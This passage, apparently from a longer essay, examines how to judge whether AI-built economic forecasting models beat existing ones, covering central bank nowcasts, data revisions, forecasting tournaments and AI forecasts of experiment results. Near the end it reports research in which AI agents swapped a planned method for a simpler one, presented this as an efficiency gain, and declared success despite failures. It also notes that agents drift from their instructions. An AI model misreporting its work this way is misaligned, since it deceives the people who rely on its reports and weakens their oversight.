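The comparison covers at most fifteen quarters, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. If the gap between the two absolute errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across quarters, the 95 percent interval for the true difference would run from about 0.05 points in the machine's favour to 0.07 in the economists'. The result therefore can't show which is better. By the power formula used earlier, confirming a true difference of 0.01 points would take almost two centuries.

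A short track record can show that the machine isn't far worse than the method it is compared with. If the two are equally accurate, a test with 80 percent power needs only six or seven quarters of data to rule out that the machine is worse by 0.1 points or more, and about 25 quarters to rule out 0.05 points. That may be all a bank needs to know if it wants a cheap second opinion.

The economists' forecasts were probably not independent of the machine's, though. The Czech National Bank's *CNB’s Forecasting and Policy Analyses System* (2024) lists a random forest among the eight models in the bank's nowcast, which weights them by past accuracy. Economists who used all the bank's models may therefore have drawn on the machine they were competing with. The period also contained no lockdown or banking crisis. Michl may be right that the machine will soon be better than the economists, but a tie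 over fifteen quarters is weak support for that prediction.

Earlier Czech studies differ on whether machine learning models beat official forecasts. In *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting*, Gawthorpe (2021) found that a random forest outperformed forecasts from the central bank and the finance ministry. In a bachelor's thesis, *Prediction of Czech GDP using mixed-frequency machine learning models*, Kotlan (2023) found that neither a random forest nor a ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) beat the official estimates.

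### When the outcome changes after publication

In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that real GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. It revised the figure to 6.2 percent a month later, and to 8.9 percent by July 2011. Statisticians make the first estimate from incomplete data and revise it as fuller records arrive.

Suppose one forecaster had predicted a fall of 4 percent and another a fall of 8 percent. Measured against the first release, their errors are 0.2 and 4.2 percentage points. Measured against the 2011 figures, the errors are 4.9 and 0.9, so the ranking reverses.

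Much smaller revisions could reverse the Czech ranking. The economists' average lead of 0.01 points a quarter adds up to only 0.15 points over fifteen quarters. If growth in one quarter lay between the two nowcasts, and the statistical office revised it by 0.1 points towards the machine's, the machine's error would fall by 0.1 and the economists' would rise by as much, a swing of 0.2 that would put the machine ahead.

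Which release to use depends on the purpose. Traders care about the first figure because markets react to it, while a central bank wants to know how the economy was actually doing and should give more weight to later ones. Forecasters therefore need to say in advance which release they will use. They also need to save the data available on each date, so that revised figures don't leak into later backtests.

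### What happened in the pandemic

American output fell at an annual rate of 32.9 percent in the second quarter of 2020, according to the first estimate. The New York Fed's nowcast, a dynamic factor model, had estimated a fall of about 14 percent. A random forest trained on earlier post-war quarters could not have predicted a fall of more than 10 percent, the record set in 1958.

The surveys used as inputs to these models also introduced errors. The main American survey of manufacturers indicated a milder downturn in April 2020 than in late 2008, because it records how many firms report a decline, not how large the decline is. It also counts slow deliveries as a sign of strong demand, but in 2020 they were slow because suppliers had closed.

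The Atlanta Fed's model came much closer, with a final estimate of −32.1 percent. It forecasts the components of spending and adds them up roughly as the official statisticians do, so it depended less on how surveys and output had moved together in milder recessions.

Data from the pandemic also distorted models estimated afterwards. If growth normally differs from its average by 0.5 percentage points and one quarter differs by 9, that quarter counts as much in a least-squares fit as 324 ordinary quarters. Lenza and Primiceri showed that economists could drop the worst months when estimating a model's coefficients, but that the model would then understate the uncertainty of its forecasts.

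The New York Fed stopped publishing its nowcast in September 2021, citing the volatility of the data. It brought back a rebuilt version two years later. The new model lets the typical size of shocks change over time and gives outliers less influence, and the bank now publishes a range of probable outcomes with each estimate.

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) also revised its short-term models, and considers the pandemic's extreme movements almost impossible to forecast in real time. Most models had already missed the timing and depth of the 2008–09 recession, then overestimated the recovery. The ECB still describes its machine-learning tools as experimental. Eurostat's *GDP nowcasting for the euro area and member countries* (2025) tested models on data from 2021 to 2024 and found that penalised regressions, which are simpler, linear models, and some averages of several models did well.

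### Shadow forecasts, overrides and records

Central banks have no common rule for deciding when a model is ready. The Czech National Bank's *Central banks’ macroeconomic forecasts* surveyed 22 of them in 2023 and found wide differences in their tools and in how much they disclose.

One common safeguard is to run old and new models in parallel. When the Czech central bank changes its main forecasting model, it often prepares a shadow forecast with the other version, so its board can see how much of any change in the outlook comes from the new model and how much from new data.

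Banks also compare new models with established ones, but a good score is useful only if the test is fair. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* reports an error score of 5.28 for language models in a backtest, against 5.48 for the bank's main model. The test covered 2019 to 2024, but one of the language models, OpenAI's o1, was trained on data up to October 2023, so it may have memorized much of the inflation data it was supposed to predict. According to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool*, the bank concluded that the technology could help analysts but not yet replace traditional models.

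Experts need to be able to override a model when they have relevant information that it doesn't use. In early 2025, American companies imported huge amounts of gold, and the Atlanta Fed's nowcast of GDP growth dropped to −2.8 percent because its calculation subtracts imports from output. Official statisticians leave out gold bought as an investment, so the bank's economists published a corrected version, which came closer to the first official figure of −0.3 percent.

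Overrides can also make forecasts worse. Fildes and colleagues studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies in 2009 and found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. People probably make large adjustments when they have real information, and small ones because they feel they ought to do something.

MNI reported that Aleš Michl, governor of the Czech National Bank, had warned against "automation complacency", or relying too heavily on forecasting models. When inflation peaked, the bank's board chose not to follow the interest rates implied by its own model. Inflation then fell from 18 percent in September 2022 to 2 percent in February 2024. That doesn't prove the board right, since nobody knows what would have happened at the model's rates.

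Good records at least let a bank learn from such decisions. Each quarter, Czech staff rerun old forecasts using what later happened to foreign demand, government policy and other outside influences. This shows how much of an error came from wrong assumptions or revised data. If the remaining errors are repeatedly in the same direction, the model itself may be at fault. According to Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková (2026), in *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*, the published reviews also cover whether experts were right to intervene. Such a review requires a record of the original data, the code version, the model's unadjusted output and the reason for each change.

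### What Shapley values explain

*AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, to explain a random forest's inflation forecasts. To calculate them, software reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

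Suppose a random forest predicts growth of 0.5 percent with no data on the current quarter. The prediction falls to 0.2 percent given only weak electricity use, to 0.3 percent given only weak truck traffic, and to −0.1 percent given both.

| Order | Effect of electricity | Effect of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity first | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Traffic first | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Shapley value (average) | −0.35 | −0.25 |

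The two values add up to the full change of −0.6 points. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software samples them or uses shortcuts based on the structure of the trees.

Shapley values can reveal a fault, such as a forecast that depends mostly on a series with a typing error. But they explain the model and not the economy, so a wrong forecast gets as clear an explanation as a right one. If electricity use and traffic always moved together, a model that used only electricity could make the same forecasts as one that used only traffic. A common way of calculating Shapley values would give all the credit to electricity in the first model and to traffic in the second. The values also depend on how the software fills in the inputs it hides. If it draws them at random, it may test the model on combinations that never occur, such as a booming factory sector with almost no electricity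 use.

### Agents with a dictionary of models

When AI agents write their own analysis code, reviewers also have to check a new program each time. Perez-Cruz (2026), in *MaRCo@BIS*, describes a system for central bankers that reduces what reviewers must check. It gives an ordinary AI coding agent plain-text instructions for each kind of task, a verified dictionary of standard economic models, and a library of tested code. An agent asked to estimate a vector autoregression can look up the specification in the dictionary instead of reconstructing it from memory, and a reviewer can compare that entry with what the agent ran.

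This should catch an agent that leaves out a variable or invents its own version of a method. It can't show that the standard model suits the question or that its identifying assumptions are right. Agents can also drift from their written instructions, as Shin found with his forecasting agents, so someone still has to read the log.

### Why statistical agencies can check faster

Statistical agencies use machine learning mostly for routine work on individual records. When an injured worker writes that she slipped on a wet floor while carrying boxes, for example, a model assigns codes for the type of accident and injury. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began coding some of its injury reports this way in 2014, and within about five years the software was assigning most of the codes.

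A statistical agency can test a record-coding model in days, even if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Experts code 1,000 randomly chosen records without seeing the model's answers. If the model agrees with them on 90 percent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A model that nowcasts a quarterly statistic can be checked against only four outcomes a year, so collecting 1,000 would take 250 years.

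High accuracy on single records doesn't guarantee an accurate total. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 firms are builders and a model classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It finds 9,500 of the builders but also labels 4,500 other firms as builders, for a total of 14,000, which is 40 percent too many. Agencies can use the expert-coded sample to estimate and correct this bias, as long as they draw new samples when businesses and the words people use for them change.

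Agencies also use models to impute missing answers, such as the income of someone who skipped that question. They can test this by hiding known answers and seeing how well the model recovers them. But people who refuse to state their income may differ from those who answer, and no test on the known answers can detect that.

In 2022, Yung and colleagues published a quality framework for statistical algorithms with five criteria: accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. Because explainability is only one of the five, an agency can accept less of it where it can check accuracy directly. This trade-off makes sense for coding injuries but is harder to apply to a forecast of next year's inflation.

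### Describing the economy and choosing policy

The case for using an accurate black box is that a bad estimate of the present also does harm. If a central bank thinks the economy is growing when it is shrinking, a clear explanation of the mistake doesn't help. Human judgement is opaque too. The Czech economists could describe the judgement in their forecasts afterwards, but nobody could rerun it on different data.

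But unelected officials who raise people's mortgage payments owe them reasons. The Czech National Bank says its way of setting policy requires a coherent and transparent story about where inflation is going. The story is also useful because firms and households who understand the bank's plans may set prices and wages accordingly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make important decisions with models they can understand instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, since the simpler model is often just as accurate. Eurostat's results for penalised regressions give her argument some support in nowcasting.

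The objection is weaker for a nowcast than for a policy decision. Officials can publish a nowcasting model's track record, compare its estimates with a simpler model's every quarter, and stop using it if it fails. They can also explain a rate rise by saying that growth is strong, without explaining how a random forest used the electricity data.

A good nowcast doesn't predict the effect of the rate rise. If the central bank usually raises rates during booms, a random forest may learn that high rates go with strong growth, as in the thermostat example. Using that pattern could improve its estimate of current economic conditions but would mislead anyone who relied on it to choose a rate.

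The Czech central bank largely uses separate models for the near term and for later quarters. Nowcasting models supply the forecast's starting point. Staff then use a structural model of households, firms and the central bank to forecast later quarters and to estimate, for example, what would happen if interest rates stayed unchanged. The bank says this model avoids the Lucas critique, but that claim is too strong because structural models can also break down when policy changes. During the first months of the pandemic, staff relied on near-term methods and judgement for the whole forecast and used the structural model mainly to check that the results were consistent.

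## What evidence would show practitioners that an AI-built model is better?

Suppose an AI system builds a model that forecasts national output with a true mean squared error (MSE) 20 percent lower than the best existing model's. A central bank that scored both models every quarter would need about ten years, on average, to move from even odds to odds of 100 to 1 that the new one is better. A firm sceptic would need about twenty years. Larger gains would show much sooner, and some other tests are faster than waiting for quarterly output.

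### Updating the odds each quarter

The calculation uses the logarithmic score described earlier. Each quarter, an observer multiplies the odds on the new model by the probability density it gave the outcome, divided by the density the old model gave it. In logarithms, this means adding the new model's lead in log score. If both models have normal errors that are independent over time, and both state the size of their errors correctly, the average lead per quarter is

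½ ln(old MSE / new MSE)

For a 20 percent reduction, this is ½ ln(1/0.8), or 0.112. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so someone who starts at even odds needs 4.61/0.112, or about 41 quarters, to reach odds of 100 to 1. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 100 needs twice as long.

| Reduction in MSE | Average gain per quarter | Quarters from even odds to 100 to 1 | Quarters from 1 to 100 to 100 to 1 |
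|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.026 | 180 | 359 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 87 | 175 |
| 20% | 0.112 | 41 | 83 |
| 50% | 0.347 | 13 | 27 |
| 80% | 0.805 | 6 | 11 |

The Diebold–Mariano test needs about 135 quarters to detect the same 20 percent improvement reliably, even when the two models' errors are closely correlated. The 41-quarter figure is lower partly because it is only an average. If the new model uses all the information in the old one, the odds after 41 quarters will typically lie between 6 to 1 and 1,800 to 1, and about one time in eighteen they will still favour the old model.

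The two methods also test different things. Diebold and Mariano's test checks whether the data rule out equal accuracy. The odds compare the hypothesis that the new model's complete set of probabilities is right with the hypothesis that the old model's is. The new model would gain 0.112 units a quarter under the first hypothesis and lose about 0.138 under the second. That gap is wider than the one between a gain of 0.112 and equal accuracy, so it takes less data to detect. But many sceptics suspect something in between, that the new model's probabilities imply greater accuracy than the old model's when it is no more accurate. In that case, the new model would still have roughly one chance in ten of reaching odds of 100 to 1 in its favour within 41 quarters.

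A crisis can cancel decades of evidence. Suppose both models miss a pandemic quarter by nine times the old model's typical error. Because the new model's forecast distribution is narrower, it loses about 10 units of log score relative to the old model, as much as it gains in 90 ordinary quarters. Distributions with fatter tails would reduce this loss. Persistent errors also make the odds look more decisive than they are. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, 41 quarters provide only about as much evidence as 14 independent ones.

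The new model's advantage may also disappear when policy changes. *LGB+* (2026) used American data to compare statistical and machine-learning models with a survey of professional forecasters. It attributes the professionals' better forecasts during policy shifts to judgement and up-to-date information that purely statistical methods lack.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed a test that avoids most of these assumptions. It lets an observer check the result after every outcome and doesn't require the forecasters' relative skill to stay constant, but it can need a lot of data. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

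### Tournaments with many questions

A forecasting tournament produces evidence faster because forecasters answer many questions at once. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a further round. In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better.

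| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

One season was enough to show that the professionals were well ahead in 2025. By the power formula used earlier, detecting a gap of 20 points took about 34 questions, while confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700, given how much the scores varied in spring. The bots have clearly caught up, but the tournament can't show who is now better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

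Close rivals are also hard to tell apart in other tournaments. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven language models on a football tournament, and none of the 21 pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. For the best system, built by Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, too high to reject equal accuracy. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* had projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

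However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

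Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows the systems the current price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't either, though they and Cassi's system came close. Matching a good market is useful, but it doesn't show that a system adds any information to the market price.

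For economists, a tournament on economic indicators is more relevant than one on car deliveries. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their language models had copied the professional consensus or the Federal Reserve's estimates, and found no evidence that they had. If the differences in score across their sixteen indicators had an average correlation of 0.3, the sixteen would be equivalent to about three independent indicators, by the formula used earlier for pooling countries. A model that was 20 percent better on all sixteen might then need about 14 quarters to show its advantage, instead of 41. For ecologists, the live NEON challenge similarly scores forecasts at many sites.

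### Predicting experiments before the results are known

Forecasts of ordinary quarters provide little evidence about what a policy would do. Predicting the result of an experiment tests a claim about cause and effect more directly, and economists run hundreds of experiments a year.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested language models on studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The procedure was as follows:

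1. Find plans that researchers had registered in public before finishing their studies.
2. Have one AI model write forecasting questions from each plan without seeing the results, and have another review them.
3. Ask the models for an average and a range, without access to the internet.
4. Match the questions to the published results, and express the errors in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

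The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, could fairly be tested on only 862 of them, from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result.

| Forecast | MSE on the 21 papers |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
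| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's error was 39 percent lower than the error from using the average effect in other papers as the forecast. The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. For five of the six, 75 to 83 percent of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80 percent, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. Vivalt suggests that researchers concentrate on questions where the AI forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy.

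This is strong evidence that the models contain useful information about treatment effects, but weaker evidence about which model is best, because the newer ones differ little and a few badly predicted papers account for much of the error. Vivalt also didn't ask human experts the same questions. Well-documented studies may be unusually easy to predict. Almost all of the studies here were randomised trials of interventions for individuals or firms, and none measured what happens when a central bank raises its interest rate.

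*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of one large behavioural experiment with its results. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts. In 2026, a team led by Ashwini Ashokkumar reported that GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 survey experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts did, though it overestimated the size of the effects. The economist Steve Bickley replied that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

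*The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The simulated participants reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Policy often depends on interactions, such as whether a tax cut works differently in a recession. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated answers can look realistic even if the model gets a treatment's effect wrong.

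Real policy changes offer a similar test at a larger scale. Before a state raises its minimum wage or a country cuts its sales tax, the builders of the rival models could publish their predictions. If the new model is right and its prediction differs from the old one's by δ standard deviations, its log score will be higher by δ²/2 on average. If the predictions differ by one standard deviation, about nine policy changes would move even odds to 100 to 1 in the new model's favour. The standard deviation has to include uncertainty about the comparison, such as whether the neighbouring state is a fair control, which can be larger than the usual standard error.

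### Choosing tests with opponents

The same formula shows why people comparing rival models should look for cases where the forecasts differ sharply. If two models' quarterly forecasts usually differ by 0.3 standard deviations, each quarter adds 0.045 units of evidence, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about 102 quarters. If they differ by two standard deviations, three outcomes are enough.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a test together and agree in advance how they will interpret the results. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising above that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy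 fifth of people, at around $100,000.

That dispute was fairly easy to resolve because a large dataset already existed and both sides were asking nearly the same question. The builders of an AI model and its critics would first have to agree on the variables, the release of the data, the scoring rule and what each side would concede if it lost. They might still disagree about the result, but the critics couldn't easily dismiss a test they had helped design.

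Critics can also test parts of a model separately, for example with the shop and payment records described earlier. For a model of a forest, they could measure how fast seedlings grow in shade and how far seeds travel. These tests might take months instead of decades. But if a model has five parts and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77 percent. Testing the parts separately also leaves the interactions between them untested.

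### How large could the gains be?

Very large gains from an AI system would show quickly, without slow tests, and optimists expect AI to produce them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recounts meeting one founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25 percent. He believes them. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences, so a few successes don't show how well such systems usually do.

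AI can also search for new tests. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system of AI agents that designs a series of tests to try to refute a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. Its tests use existing databases, so it can find overlooked evidence but can't produce new observations.

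Pessimists reply that much of the future may be unpredictable, however good the model. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used detailed records on thousands of American families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and only about 5 percent for the other outcomes. These models did little better than a simple regression with four variables.

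Suppose 90 percent of the old output model's squared error comes from events nobody could have foreseen. A perfect model would then cut that error by only 10 percent, and it would take 87 quarters to move from even odds to 100 to 1 that the new model is better. Nobody knows the true share for national output. The limit is partly visible in Vivalt's data, where sampling noise in the experiments accounted for about two-fifths of Astra's squared error in cases with available standard errors.

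A model can also explain the economy better and forecast it worse. Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued that this can happen when the economy shifts unexpectedly. Suppose a causal model correctly predicts average growth of 2 percent, and an unforeseen change then lowers the average to 1 percent, with quarterly growth varying randomly around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Until someone adjusts the model, its mean squared error (MSE) is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25. From the second quarter after the change, a forecaster who repeats last quarter's growth has an MSE of 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. The causal model may still be the better guide to what a tax cut would do.

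The optimists have better evidence on questions that resolve often, where recent progress has been rapid, but the pessimists' argument is stronger for national output because existing forecasts may already be close to the limit of achievable accuracy. Experiments and policy changes are therefore a better test than quarterly forecasts for a model that claims to predict the effects of policy.

### How experts change their minds

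The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8 percent more. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

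This is good evidence that eminent scientists can discourage newcomers, at least in the life sciences. It doesn't show that established scientists refuse to change their minds, or that the newcomers' theories are closer to the truth. David Hull and colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in which British scientists accepted Darwin's theory. Within a few years of getting the new magnetic and earthquake data, most geologists accepted that continents move.

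Some forecasters have changed their minds about AI within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks the models are close, because they do well in live tournaments and can solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the tournament results.

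The economist Jason Furman has been persuaded mostly by using AI himself. He told Irwin that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists. His reasons were speed and factual reliability, which he can check within hours. These reasons support using AI for routine analysis, but they are weak evidence that an AI-built model of the economy is right.

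Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found in experiments that development officials and researchers responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain an estimate was. A clear set of odds might therefore persuade them too easily if it leaves out the assumptions behind it.

### Persuasive but wrong models

Practitioners could also accept a bad model because it comes with a convincing explanation. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed models are better than the existing one, and reviewers are persuaded by 90 percent of the better models and 50 percent of the others. Only about 9 percent of the persuasive models would be better. If AI makes every model's write-up more fluent, reviewers learn even less from being persuaded.

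AI agents can also wrongly convince themselves that their work has succeeded. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four machine-learning research projects, and three failed. In one, the agent ran into time limits with 1 percent of the training steps done, replaced the planned method with a simpler one and described the change as a vast gain in efficiency. They also report that agents tend to declare success despite obvious failures. These agents used 2025 models, and newer ones may do this less, but the example shows why someone should compare the finished model with the original plan.

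How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly adopting a model would do ten times as much harm as rightly adopting it would do good, a central bank should wait until the odds that the model is better reach 10 to 1. Starting from even odds, a model with a 20 percent lower mean squared error would take about 21 quarters to reach that level. A bank that uses the model only as a second opinion can start much sooner, because it can easily stop.

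### Trust earned in other fields

An AI system's record in fields where checking is fast can reasonably change a sceptic's initial odds that its model is better. Suppose its successes elsewhere persuade an economist to raise those odds from 1:100 to 1:10. The model from the first example would then need about 62 quarters to reach 100:1, instead of 83. That saves about five years, but the economist would still wait more than fifteen.

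How much an AI system's success at other tasks should change the odds that its model is better depends on how similar the tasks are. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that researchers state both the claim their evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't. A record of proving difficult theorems supports the claim that a system can find proofs that pass a formal check, but not the stronger claim that it also judges well when nothing checks its reasoning. A developer can train a system on thousands of proofs with reliable feedback, but there aren't nearly as many national economies to train it on.

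Practitioners can more easily justify deferring to a system when its record comes from closely related questions, includes the failures, and shows that the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Vivalt's results come close to such a record for forecasting a new trial of, say, a school programme. A government that can't wait for the trial could sensibly rely on the forecast, especially if the alternative is an official's guess. The same record is only modest evidence that the system can forecast the effects of a new monetary policy rule, because hardly any of the experiments measured how a whole economy responds.
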